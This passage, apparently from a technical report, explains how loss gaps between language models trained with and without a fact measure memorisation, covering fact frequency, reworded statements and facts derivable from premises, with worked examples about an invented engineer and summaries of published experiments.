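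A more basic problem for facts is that random prefixes come from all kinds of text, most of which doesn't call for a town. Suppose a model has no information about an accountant but gives London a probability of 0.03 after "was born in" and an average of 0.0001 after random prefixes. The ratio is then 300, far above the values of about 3 to 4 that Tiwari and colleagues list for common phrases, even though the model is only guessing.

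The same sentence with other people's names would be a better reference. The model would give London about 0.03 there too, so the ratio would be close to 1. This amounts to the no-knowledge baseline for a single value, estimated inside one model. It can't replace retraining, because a high ratio could come either from a training sentence that gives the birthplace or from other information about the accountant. Only retraining without the sentences that state the birthplace can distinguish between the two.

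### Which facts fit in the model

Frequency also affects which facts a model has room to store. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) puts the capacity for facts at about 2.2 bits per parameter, compared with Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits for random tokens. A birthplace drawn evenly from 800 cities takes 9.6 bits to store. At 2.2 bits per parameter, a model with 110 million parameters could store about 25 million such facts if it stored nothing else. Zhao and colleagues' annotation program found 54.6 million facts in Wikipedia, so a model of that size would have to leave many out.

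Training favours frequent facts because it lowers the total loss over the whole text. If the model hasn't learned a birthplace, each statement of it adds about 6.7 nats to the total. A birthplace stated 100 times therefore adds about 670 nats, though storing it takes no more room than storing one that appears once. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work that also attributes the preference for frequent knowledge to limited capacity.

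*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the result as a cut-off, in which a model memorises facts above a certain frequency and misses those below it, and larger models have a lower cut-off. In practice the change is gradual. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Among the 16 models in their main analysis, the number of parameters and the number of published works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. The number of published works only approximates how often the training data mentions a topic. It also rises with the number of different facts to learn, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of variety.

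In one of Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with controlled data, 8,000 out of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest. The finished model predicted these people's attributes confidently and correctly, but it was right only about 50% of the time for everyone else.

*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that a model's accuracy on facts falls below what its capacity allows whenever the facts in the training data contain more information than the model can hold. The shortfall is worse when frequencies are skewed, for example when a few facts are stated very often and most are stated only a few times.

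*Cram Less to Fit More* proposes removing some of the training data, using only the training loss to choose what to remove. This reduces the number of facts and makes their frequencies more even. The paper's lay summary describes the method as skipping facts the model can't learn and giving more weight to rarer ones that it can. On partly artificial data, the method raised accuracy to the capacity limit. On annotated Wikipedia text, a model with 110 million parameters memorised 1.3 times as many facts as with standard training, and matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on all the data.

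Skewed frequencies can also help. Zucchet and colleagues found that some skew shortened the plateau, because the model could learn how to recall facts from the people who appeared most often. When training was short or there were many people, the model learned more overall with moderately uneven frequencies than with even ones. Their result is mainly about limited training time, while Ye and colleagues' is about limited capacity.

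The loss gap for one fact therefore depends partly on the other facts in the training data. A rare birthplace might have almost no gap in a small model trained on all of Wikipedia, and a large one in the same model trained on a tenth of the articles. Masking many facts at once could also free capacity in the comparison model, which might then learn the remaining facts better than the exposed model does. Those facts would have negative gaps even though both models trained on them. Masking only Odile Marrenbach's birthplace would free about ten bits, which is too little to matter.

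## Reworded statements of the same fact

Web pages usually word the same fact differently. One page might say that Odile Marrenbach was born in Kecskemét, and another might mention "her birthplace, Kecskemét". If researchers measure the loss gap on the exact sentence that taught the exposed model, the gap may be large because the model memorised the wording. The model could have learned that "Kecskemét" follows those words and still be unable to predict the town anywhere else. If researchers withhold only that sentence from the comparison model, it may learn the birthplace from the other page, which makes the gap too small.

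### Crossing the training and test wordings

Two exposed models and two test sentences can separate the wording from the fact. One exposed model trains on the original sentence ten times, and the other trains on ten different rewordings of it. The comparison model trains on none of these. One then measures the loss on the town's name in the original sentence, "Odile Marrenbach, a bridge engineer, was born in Kecskemét", and in a new rewording that no model has trained on, such as "The birthplace of the bridge engineer Odile Marrenbach is Kecskemét". Suppose the gaps are as follows:

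| Training text | Gap on the original sentence (nats) | Gap on the new rewording (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence, ten times | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Ten rewordings | 4.5 | 4.3 |

The first model's gap is 4.2 nats larger on its training sentence than on the new rewording. Part of that difference could arise because the original sentence is simply a better cue for the town. The second model provides a check, because it has trained on neither test sentence. Its two gaps differ by only 0.2 nats, so the effect of the stored wording is

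(6.2 − 2.0) − (4.5 − 4.3) = 4.0 nats

On the new rewording, the model's loss on the town is still 2.0 nats lower than the comparison model's, so it assigns the town about seven times the probability.

The comparison model's losses cancel out of this calculation, so the wording effect depends only on the two exposed models. The calculation still combines the noise of four losses. If they vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the result has a standard deviation of 1 nat.

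Other sets of gaps would mean different things:

| Original, tested on original | Original, tested on new rewording | Rewordings, tested on original | Rewordings, tested on new rewording | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.9 | Both kinds of training taught the fact, and the model can use it in either wording |
| 6.2 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.3 | Repetition taught only the wording, or taught the fact in a form that the new wording doesn't bring out |
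| 6.2 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.2 | The new rewording is a poor test, for example because the town comes before the person's name |
| 6.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Neither kind of training taught anything that carries over to another wording |

### The last words before the value

The second row of that table has two possible explanations, and an experiment with invented capitals shows that the second is realistic. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained the small open model Pythia-410M on 1,000 made-up country–capital pairs, always worded "The capital of X is Y". The model then completed this wording correctly for 99.5% of the tested facts. It did almost as well after "I know that the capital of X is", but it was right for only 3.9% after "X's capital is" and for none after the list entry "- Capital of X:".

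A second model had the same training on these facts, but had first trained on the capitals of other invented countries in five formats, including questions and entries such as "Capital of A: B". It completed the list entry correctly for 97.7% of the new facts, although it had never seen those facts in that format. On the original wording, the two models' losses on the first token of the answer differed by only 0.04 nats, which was within the noise, so a loss gap measured on that wording would have been about the same for both.

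The words just before the answer mattered most. Jang and colleagues compared 16 wordings by how many of these words they shared with the training sentence. Accuracy was 2% with one shared word, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. Putting an unrelated 30-token passage in front of the request made little difference. A test sentence that changes the description of Marrenbach but still ends in "was born in" is therefore barely a rewording for this purpose, and a good set of tests should vary the ending.

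The first model had stored the capitals even though it failed on the list entry. When the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state produced by the original wording, its accuracy on the list entry rose from zero to 96.3%. So a gap near zero on one rewording is weak evidence that a model hasn't stored a fact. These results are accuracies, which can stay the same when loss falls.

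### Injecting facts during pre-training

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) introduced a test of new facts at three depths. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented entities, such as a future government of Mars, and prepared 15 test sentences for each passage. Five were copied from the passage, five reworded those sentences but kept the same final phrase, and five required combining several statements. The researchers measured the log-probability of each test sentence's final phrase.

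They then resumed training OLMo, an open model, from saved checkpoints, using its normal data and settings. Every 100 steps, they replaced part of a batch with the invented passages. In one version the model received the same passages ten times, in another it received a new paraphrase each time, and in a third it received the passages only once. Training then continued on ordinary text.

The log-probability of the final phrases rose quickly after each injection, then gradually fell. The rise was largest for sentences in the original wording, smaller for reworded ones and smallest for those that combined statements. When the injections were paraphrases, the difference between the original and reworded sentences almost disappeared, as in the second row of the Marrenbach example.

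Identical copies produced a larger improvement than paraphrases at all three depths, even on reworded sentences, but the model also tended to forget what it learned from the copies faster. By the last measurement, at 2,000 steps, the two had led to similar improvements. A comparison made just after the last injection would have shown a larger improvement from the copies.

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the improvement remained:

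share retained = (log-probability now − before the first injection) / (peak after the last injection − before the first injection)

This share fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The slopes below are for the 7-billion-parameter model, and a higher figure means faster forgetting.

| Training before the injections | Original wording: copies | Original wording: paraphrases | Reworded: copies | Reworded: paraphrases |
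|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 billion tokens | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 500 billion tokens | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The advantage of training on paraphrases rather than copies was clearest at the earliest checkpoint. At the latest checkpoint, when tested on reworded sentences, the model forgot the facts equally fast whether it had trained on copies or paraphrases.

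Because the reference is the same model before the injections, the improvement also includes whatever the model learned from the passages as a group.

### When paraphrases help

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had found a much larger benefit from paraphrases. In their experiments with artificial biographies, varying the wording raised a model's recall of the facts from 9.7% to 96.6%. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, suggest that batch size explains the disagreement. Paraphrasing helped in their experiments only when batches were small, and Chang and colleagues mostly used large batches of 2,048 sequences.

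Lee and colleagues continued training OLMo-2 models on 36 recent computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports. Every version of the training used the same number of tokens about these documents. The researchers tested the models with sentences very close to the originals and with multiple-choice questions about the same facts. The results below come from a run of the 7-billion-parameter model under conditions close to those of its original training.

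| Training text | Log-probability of the answer | Gain over no training | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | −16.30 | | 34.3% |
| Originals | −10.00 | 6.30 | 37.2% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | −10.33 | 5.97 | 37.5% |
| Originals, paraphrases and explanatory texts | −9.56 | 6.74 | 40.3% |
| Explanatory texts only | −11.99 | 4.31 | 42.3% |

The explanatory texts were blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions with answers. The model trained only on these texts had the smallest gain in log-probability on the test sentences but answered the most questions correctly. The test sentences nearly repeated the original sentences, which were not in that model's training data. Ranking the models by their loss gaps on these test sentences would have put the most accurate model last.

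### Learning the style of the text

Even a loss gap on completely new wording can come from something other than the fact. In FictionalQA, the dataset of fictional events that GPT-4o wrote, each event appears in several documents and in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could therefore hold out some documents about each event, all the documents in one style, or every document about a third of the events.

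Loss on the held-out documents first fell and then rose as the models overfitted. It reached a slightly lower minimum when other documents about the same events were in the training data, so most of the improvement also occurred for events the models had never trained on. Loss on the answers to questions improved about as much when the researchers held out all the news articles or all the blog posts as when they held out only individual documents.

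Their multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4o couldn't answer without the relevant document, showed the same pattern. These are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model:

| Questions about | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in training | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Held-out events | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The two improvements differ by 0.5 points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points even if we treat all the questions (1,984 in the first group and 1,052 in the second) as independent, so the difference is no evidence that the model learned the individual facts.

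Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that their models seem to be learning mainly "distributionally, not atomically", meaning that they pick up general patterns of the fictional texts more than separate facts. Their error analysis suggests that one such pattern may involve the phrase "Western and Eastern", which appeared among the options in nearly a third of the questions, often where it made no sense. The untrained model frequently chose it. In about a quarter of the answers that became correct for events in training, the model had stopped choosing this phrase, compared with 30% for held-out events.

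In the Marrenbach example, part of the 2.0-nat gap on the new rewording could also come from the style of the training biographies. Subtracting the average gap on untreated biographies in the same style would correct for this.

### Preferring one wording over another

A model's memory of wording can also be measured on its own. For Hubble, the set of models trained with randomly inserted texts, Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and inserted only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They drew the pairs from two existing collections, based on news articles, Wikipedia and questions from Quora. They checked which sentence in each pair the model assigned a higher probability. A model with no memory of the wording would assign the higher probability to the inserted sentence about half the time.

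The models began to show lower loss on the inserted sentence than on the other with as few as four copies. Knowing the fact helps little in this test, because both sentences state it. One sentence may still sound more natural than the other, but randomly choosing which to insert evens this out over many pairs. For a single pair, one would have to subtract the loss difference between the two sentences in a model trained on neither.

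A model may have memorised a fact even if its loss is lower on one wording of it than on others. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies, using a different paraphrase for each copy. A program checked that every paraphrase kept all the personal details. In one test, the models had to choose a missing detail from a list of candidates, given the rest of the biography in its original wording. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on identical copies reached 100% accuracy, and the one trained on paraphrases reached 89%. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the other if the number of copies was high. Memory of the original wording was less useful there because the prompt contained less of it.

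However, training on many paraphrases didn't always enable a model to use the information in a new wording. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased biographies couldn't produce the personal details itself. At both sizes, models trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, still scored at chance on the original questions.

### Repeated statements and varied examples

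Wording also affects whether a model can still answer questions about a fact after learning others. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts, one after another, to the open model Qwen3-4B. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In some runs, the training data for each fact was a single statement in two formats, while in others it was 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

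After the twentieth fact, the researchers asked new questions about the first 19, and counted an answer as correct only if it gave exactly what the question required. Accuracy was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. In a replication with a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8% respectively.

The varied examples contained more than paraphrases, so wording can't explain the whole difference. A separate experiment, in which the model learned one fact at a time, came closer to isolating the effect of wording. After training on repeated statements, the model often restated the fact without answering the question. Accuracy was 27.4 points higher when the graders accepted such answers. With 24 different prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it, the increase was 5.4 points. Training the model longer on the repeated statement did not consistently improve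 its answers to questions that required using the fact.

It would be easy to conclude that facts learned from varied examples last longer. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training on one fact followed by ten others, and varying the two parts separately:

| First fact | Later facts | Accuracy on the first fact |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | Repeated statements | 9.0% |
| Varied examples | Repeated statements | 7.8% |
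| Repeated statement | Varied examples | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | Varied examples | 44.2% |

Forgetting depended on how the model learned the later facts. The researchers note that training on repeated statements also changed the model's parameters more than the same number of steps on varied examples, which may account for some of the forgetting.

Losses would have suggested that the model had forgotten less than its answers indicated. In the runs with 20 repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In these cases, the log-probability of a standard sentence stating the fact had kept a median of 69% of its original increase. Most of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. The model could have kept the fact itself, the wording of the statement or both, and a test on one standard sentence doesn't show which.

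### Finding and removing reworded statements

Exact matching is a poor way to find every statement of a fact. Wei and colleagues used it to remove overlapping web documents from Hubble's training data. For texts of 11 to 40 tokens, they removed a document only if it contained the whole text. For longer texts, they looked for shared passages half as long as the text. This worked for counting copies, but a document that reworded the sentence about Marrenbach would have stayed in the data.

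Near-duplicates caused a problem even among the texts that Wei and colleagues inserted. One set, ELLie, tests whether models understand sentences with words left out. Many of its examples share a first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. The random assignment sometimes gave one such example 16 copies and a closely related one none. On the examples with no copies, the standard models scored near zero, but the models trained on the insertions scored above 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that they couldn't use ELLie to study dilution. If they had treated those examples as unaffected by the insertions and subtracted the gap between the models on them, they would have removed part of the real effect of the copies.

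A better search starts from the fact and collects every passage that mentions both the person, including by nickname or pronoun, and the value. The entity labels that Gottesman and colleagues added to Wikipedia help with this step. A language model can then classify each passage by whether it states the fact. This second step is necessary because many passages that mention both names don't state the fact, as Kandpal and colleagues found. Deleting every passage that mentions both would also remove other information about Marrenbach and could make the gap too large. A short phrase such as "the Kecskemét-born engineer" should count as a statement of the fact, but "She visited Kecskemét in 1998" should not. The researchers can then mask the town's name wherever a passage states the birthplace.

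One way to check the search is to plant reworded statements in the corpus and count how many it finds. If it finds 90 out of 100, it probably misses at least a tenth of those already there, since planted statements tend to be plainer than those in ordinary text. Searching for the exact phrase that gives the answer isn't enough. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training on explanatory texts led to the best multiple-choice results, even though these texts contained the answer phrases less often than the originals or the paraphrases did.

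The crossed design shows how much a missed statement would matter. If the comparison model trains on some rewordings by mistake, then

measured gap = full gap − gap produced by the missed rewordings alone

Suppose that the exposed model trains on the original sentence about Marrenbach and on ten rewordings, and that the search finds only the original. The comparison model then trains on the same ten rewordings as the second model in the earlier example, which had gaps of 4.5 and 4.3 nats. With made-up losses to match:

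| Test sentence | Loss with no statements | Loss with the ten missed rewordings | Exposed model's loss | Full gap (nats) | Measured gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| New rewording | 7.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 0.2 |

The exposed model learned Marrenbach's birthplace well, but so did the comparison model, from the missed rewordings. This removed most of the gap due to the fact and left the part due to the wording of the original sentence, so the measured gaps make it look as if the exposed model memorised one sentence and learned almost nothing about the birthplace. A single missed rewording would usually shrink the gap less, since one copy of a biography was barely detectable in Hubble.

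## Facts the model can work out from other facts

A comparison model may still predict a fact after researchers have withheld every statement of it, however worded. For example, if the training text says that Odile Marrenbach's mother was Judit and that Judit's mother was Vilma, the model may work out that Vilma was Odile's maternal grandmother. A fact is derivable if a model can predict it from other statements in its training data, called premises, none of which states the fact itself.

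Some derivable facts follow by logic. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write derivations as rules that connect facts. In their notation, a rule for grandmothers would be

(A, mother, B) and (B, mother, C) → (A, maternal grandmother, C)

The deductive closure of a set of facts is everything those facts imply, found by applying all the rules until nothing new follows. In one of the paper's examples, Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross and Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, so Camila's child is Wyatt. This holds in the paper's invented families, but in a real family Wyatt could be Camila's stepson.

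Other facts can be inferred only as likely. For example, Gergely Ostrovay's name suggests that he is Hungarian. If a comparison model gives "Hungarian" a probability of 0.85 from the name alone, its loss is 0.16 nats, so a model trained on the fact can beat it by at most 0.16 nats. A common birthplace limits the gap in the same way.

A text can also state the same relationship in reverse, as in "Judit's daughter is Odile" and "Odile's mother is Judit". Readers treat these as one fact, but language models often learn one without the other. The size of a loss gap depends on what the comparison model actually derives, which may be much less than everything that could be deduced.

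### What a small gap leaves undecided

If the comparison model can derive the grandmother's name, its loss on "Vilma" is low and the gap is small. The exposed model may also derive the name, may have stored a sentence that states it, or may do both. Its loss is low in all three cases, so we can't tell them apart from the gap. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites research that found both routes in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where some internal circuits reasoned in two steps and others took a shortcut to the answer.

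Being able to derive a fact can also reduce how much a model stores. At each training step, the pressure to raise the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.998 when p is 0.002, but only 0.1 when the model already derives the name with a probability of 0.9, which leaves little pressure to memorise the name separately.

### Portal numbers with easy and hard rules

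Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested how derivability affects memorisation, using their invented files about job applicants. The model had to read a file and give the applicant's portal number. A hidden rule computed this number from details in the file, such as the minute of submission and the recruiter's queue. The files stayed identical across five versions of the task, and only the rule changed:

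| Rule | How it produces the digits of the portal number |
|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the job's code in a ten-entry table and add the submission minute after it |
| 2 | Copy four digits from the file and shift each by a fixed amount |
| 3 | Add up several details to make two two-digit numbers |
| 4 | Take the last four digits of a weighted sum of three details |
| 5 | Take the last four digits of a weighted sum of all six details |

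Under rule 4, for example, an applicant with submission minute 47, queue 5 and source code 2 gets 167 × 47 + 1,103 × 5 + 1,667 × 2 = 16,698, so the portal number ends in 6698. If the submission minute were 48, it would end in 6865.

The researchers trained Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters on 1,000 applicants. To test whether a model had learned the rule, they gave it the files of applicants it had never trained on. To measure memorisation, they prompted it with only the applicant's name and application number, without the file.

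The models learned only rule 1, with an accuracy of 0.3 to 1.0 on new applicants. They never learned rule 2, even though it just shifts digits. Whether a fact can be worked out from other facts therefore depends on the model and its training as well as on the rule.

At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the models had memorised almost none of the portal numbers under rule 1, and more under every other rule. That checkpoint came at epochs 15 to 53 for rule 1 and within the first ten epochs for the others. The models that learned the rule therefore memorised less, even though they had made more passes over the numbers.

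Longer training widened the difference. Under rule 4, the two larger models eventually reproduced 15% to 20% of the training applicants' numbers without the file. In separate runs of 425 epochs on 200 applicants, the target model's probability for the right number was less than 10 times the reference model's under rule 1 (a loss gap of less than 2.3 nats) and several thousand times the reference model's under rule 5 (roughly 8 nats).

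In this experiment, a small gap is good evidence that the model stored little, because removing the file also removed the premises. In the case of Marrenbach's grandmother, a closed-book test can't remove the premises if the model has stored them in its parameters.

### Inferences from many documents

The portal-number models had all the details they needed in one file. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can also combine evidence from many training documents. The paper calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning, where "out-of-context" means that the evidence appears in training but not in the prompt.

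In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between five hidden cities and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The training documents referred to the hidden cities by labels such as "City 50337" and never by name. When asked which city a label stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right one, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average. GPT-3.5 did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the cities during training.

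Deleting every sentence that names City 50337 as Paris would not have stopped the models from learning this fact. The distances they inferred it from would also be hard to find, since no single distance identifies the city. But each hidden city had about 5,000 training examples, and results on the harder tasks varied considerably between runs and prompts, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a model would infer a birthplace from a few scattered hints in web text.

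*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model can infer the most likely explanation for an observation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always replies in German, but included no examples of its German replies. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own replies were in German and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when the conversation contained no earlier replies. A control model that had not been trained on the descriptions did not produce the names. GPT-4o failed this test for the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed for all three.

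Inferences like this can produce a positive gap on a fact that neither model trained on, when only the exposed model trained on the facts it follows from. For example, if only the exposed model trains on Pangolin's description, it will probably have a lower loss on "Pangolin" after a German conversation, even though neither model trained on any German conversations.

### Combining two stored facts

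To work out who Marrenbach's grandmother was, a model has to recall who Marrenbach's mother was and then recall who that woman's mother was, without writing down the first name. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models struggle to combine facts from training, although they easily combine facts given in the prompt.

Balesni and colleagues tested this on invented couples. They fine-tuned several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts were in separate documents, and each fact was worded in 30 ways. The models could answer questions about either fact, and could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

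For two of the models, the researchers also measured loss, which was about the same on the right city as on a city picked at random from the other answers. If a comparison model had only premises like these, the loss gap would barely shrink.

The models did better in two other settings. They could sometimes combine the facts when both were in the same training document. When one fact was new and the other came from pre-training, they answered about 20% of questions correctly, and their loss fell well below the level for random answers. The second setting can arise with real birthplaces. If a page says that Marrenbach was born in the same town as the composer Zoltán Kodály, the model may already have learned from many other pages that Kodály was born in Kecskemét, so it might work out that Marrenbach was born there too.

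More repetition may also help. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, trained a model to memorise who was whose mother. They then added facts about where the children had studied, and asked where a given mother's child had studied. Accuracy was 14% when the model had spent up to 15 epochs memorising the first set of facts, and 36% after 20 epochs. The researchers conclude that memorisation supports reasoning, but the evidence is weak because the improvement appeared at only one setting. Multiple-choice accuracy was 16% after both 15 and 20 epochs. With both facts in the prompt, the model answered 95% of the questions correctly.

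The type of training text seems to matter more. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on 100,000 invented biographies that included each person's friend and enemy. With ordinary biographies, the models correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding sentences that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy to as much as 76% on new questions about those people, but accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else.

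Zhang and Chen (November 2026) reported a similar limit in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* for models trained to predict every token. Three architectures answered almost no two-step questions if the entity linking the two facts had not appeared in any two-step training example. Zhang and Chen then designed models that pass the linking entity on to a second round of processing. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When the new models were trained to predict every token, their accuracy rose and then declined, although they could still recall both facts.

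For an obscure person, then, a comparison model probably can't combine two premises from separate pages. This is less certain for the largest models. Balesni and colleagues found signs that larger models were better at answering real two-step questions immediately, but these models may have memorised some of the answers.

### Stating the link from the other end

A model trained on "Odile's mother is Judit" may be unable to complete "Judit's daughter is". Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B after A, but doesn't directly teach it to predict A after B.

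*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether models can reverse facts they have seen in only one direction, using four sets of invented facts. The training data gave many other facts in both directions. Models trained on next-token prediction still scored near zero on the reversed facts. Models trained to restore hidden words did better, reaching 45% or 86% on facts about invented celebrities, depending on the method and model.

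These methods worked only if training sometimes hid the name that the reversed question asks for. When the researchers never hid it, accuracy fell to zero. They also compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reversal, and found that the two were far apart. They concluded that the models seem to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact.

The reversal curse makes it easier to withhold a fact. "Among the engineers born in Kecskemét was Odile Marrenbach" trains a model to predict her name from the town. If the annotation misses this sentence, the comparison model will probably get little help in predicting the town from her name. But a small gap on the town is weak evidence about whether the model can predict her name, so the two directions need separate tests.

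Some training data weakens the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the fine-tuning data for a 1-billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. Wu, Das and colleagues trained a model to memorise facts about mothers, then trained it on the reversed form of some of them. Its accuracy on the reversed form of the others rose from zero to 26%. It is therefore safer to also mask any reversed statements the search finds.

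### Random values and missing premises

The surest way to prevent a model from working out a fact from other facts is to use random values. In the favourite-number task of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, a comparison model that gives equal probability to all 10,000 possible numbers has a loss of 9.2 nats, so the gap between its loss and that of a model that has memorised the number can be almost that large.

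This method only works for facts that researchers insert themselves. It may also overstate how much a model memorises about real people, since the portal-number models memorised more when they couldn't work out the answer from other facts.

For real facts, researchers can also withhold the premises. Research on unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) shows how hard these premises are to find. Wu, Yadav and colleagues count a fact as deeply unlearned only if it can no longer be deduced from the facts that remain. They built a test with 400 family relationships among 100 invented people, connected by 48 rules.

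There is usually more than one way to block a derivation. To stop a model from working out who Marrenbach's grandmother was, one can withhold either who her mother was or who that woman's mother was. Wu, Yadav and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts to remove for more than half of the facts they examined. A set is minimal if putting back any part of it would let the model derive the target fact again.

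They then tried four unlearning methods on four models. The methods either failed to remove enough of the supporting facts or removed more than 20% of the unrelated ones. Masking the premises during training avoids this damage because it can target chosen statements, but someone still has to identify the premises. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes this as working backwards from a fact to the premises that could be used to reconstruct it. Statistical clues are harder to withhold, since a biography of Gergely Ostrovay has to contain his name.

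### Withholding the fact, its premises, or both

A factorial design trains a model on each combination of fact and premises. For Marrenbach's family, the fact is "Odile Marrenbach's maternal grandmother was Vilma", and the premises are that Odile's mother was Judit and that Judit's mother was Vilma. Suppose that "Vilma" is a single token and that 0.2% of grandmothers in the training text have this name, so the no-knowledge baseline is 6.2 nats. Four models trained by the same recipe might have these losses on the name:

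| | Premises in training | Premises withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in training | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fact withheld | 0.9 | 6.2 |

The ordinary loss gap compares the two models that trained on the premises:

gap with premises = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 nats

The other two models give the gap when there is nothing to derive the name from:

gap without premises = 6.2 − 0.2 = 6.0 nats

The difference of 5.2 nats is the overlap, the part of the improvement that either the statement or the premises could provide. The premises alone lower the loss by 6.2 − 0.9 = 5.3 nats, so this comparison model is good at deriving the name.

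Other results would point to different explanations (all losses and gaps are in nats):

| Both in training | Only premises | Only fact | Neither | Gap with premises | Gap without premises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 6.0 | The statement can teach the name, and so can the premises |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.0 | The model can't combine the premises |
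| 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | The statement taught almost nothing, and the model derives the name |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | The search missed a statement or a premise |

The first and third rows both have a small ordinary gap, and only the losses of the models trained without the premises distinguish them. In the last row, the model trained on neither the fact nor the premises has a loss far below the no-knowledge baseline, so it must have had another source for the fact. For example, a text might mention that Vilma was the maternal grandmother of Odile's brother.

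Even the 6.0 nats in the first row show only that the statement can teach the grandmother's name to a model that has no other way to predict it. The model trained on everything also has the premises, so it may have stored less of the name separately, as happened with the easiest portal-number rule.

The design needs four training runs instead of two, or eight if researchers withhold each premise separately. With the same noise as in the crossed-wording example, the overlap has a standard deviation of 1 nat, so researchers could easily detect an overlap of 5.2 nats with a single set of runs, but not one of 0.5 nats.

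Researchers could use the same training runs to test many families by masking facts and premises at random. Suppose they train 100 models and, for each family, mask the fact in a random half of them and the premises in an independently chosen half. Each combination then occurs in about 25 models, and the standard deviation of the overlap falls to 0.2 nats. But every model would miss half of the facts and premises, and might learn less about how families and names usually go together. Masking each with a probability of 10% would preserve more of this general knowledge, but on average only one of the 100 models would lack both the fact and the premises for any given family.

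## What a loss gap says about recall and storage

If a loss gap is well above the noise, and researchers have ruled out frequency, wording and derivation as explanations, they can conclude that exposure to the fact made its value more probable. The gap doesn't show whether the model can state the fact, because that depends on how probable the value has become, and the gap only measures how much its probability rose.

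### Large gaps and wrong answers

The simplest way to generate an answer is greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable next token. The table gives made-up probabilities for three values, each one token long.

| Comparison model: right answer | Exposed model: right answer | Exposed model: likeliest wrong answer | Gap (nats) | Answer under greedy decoding |
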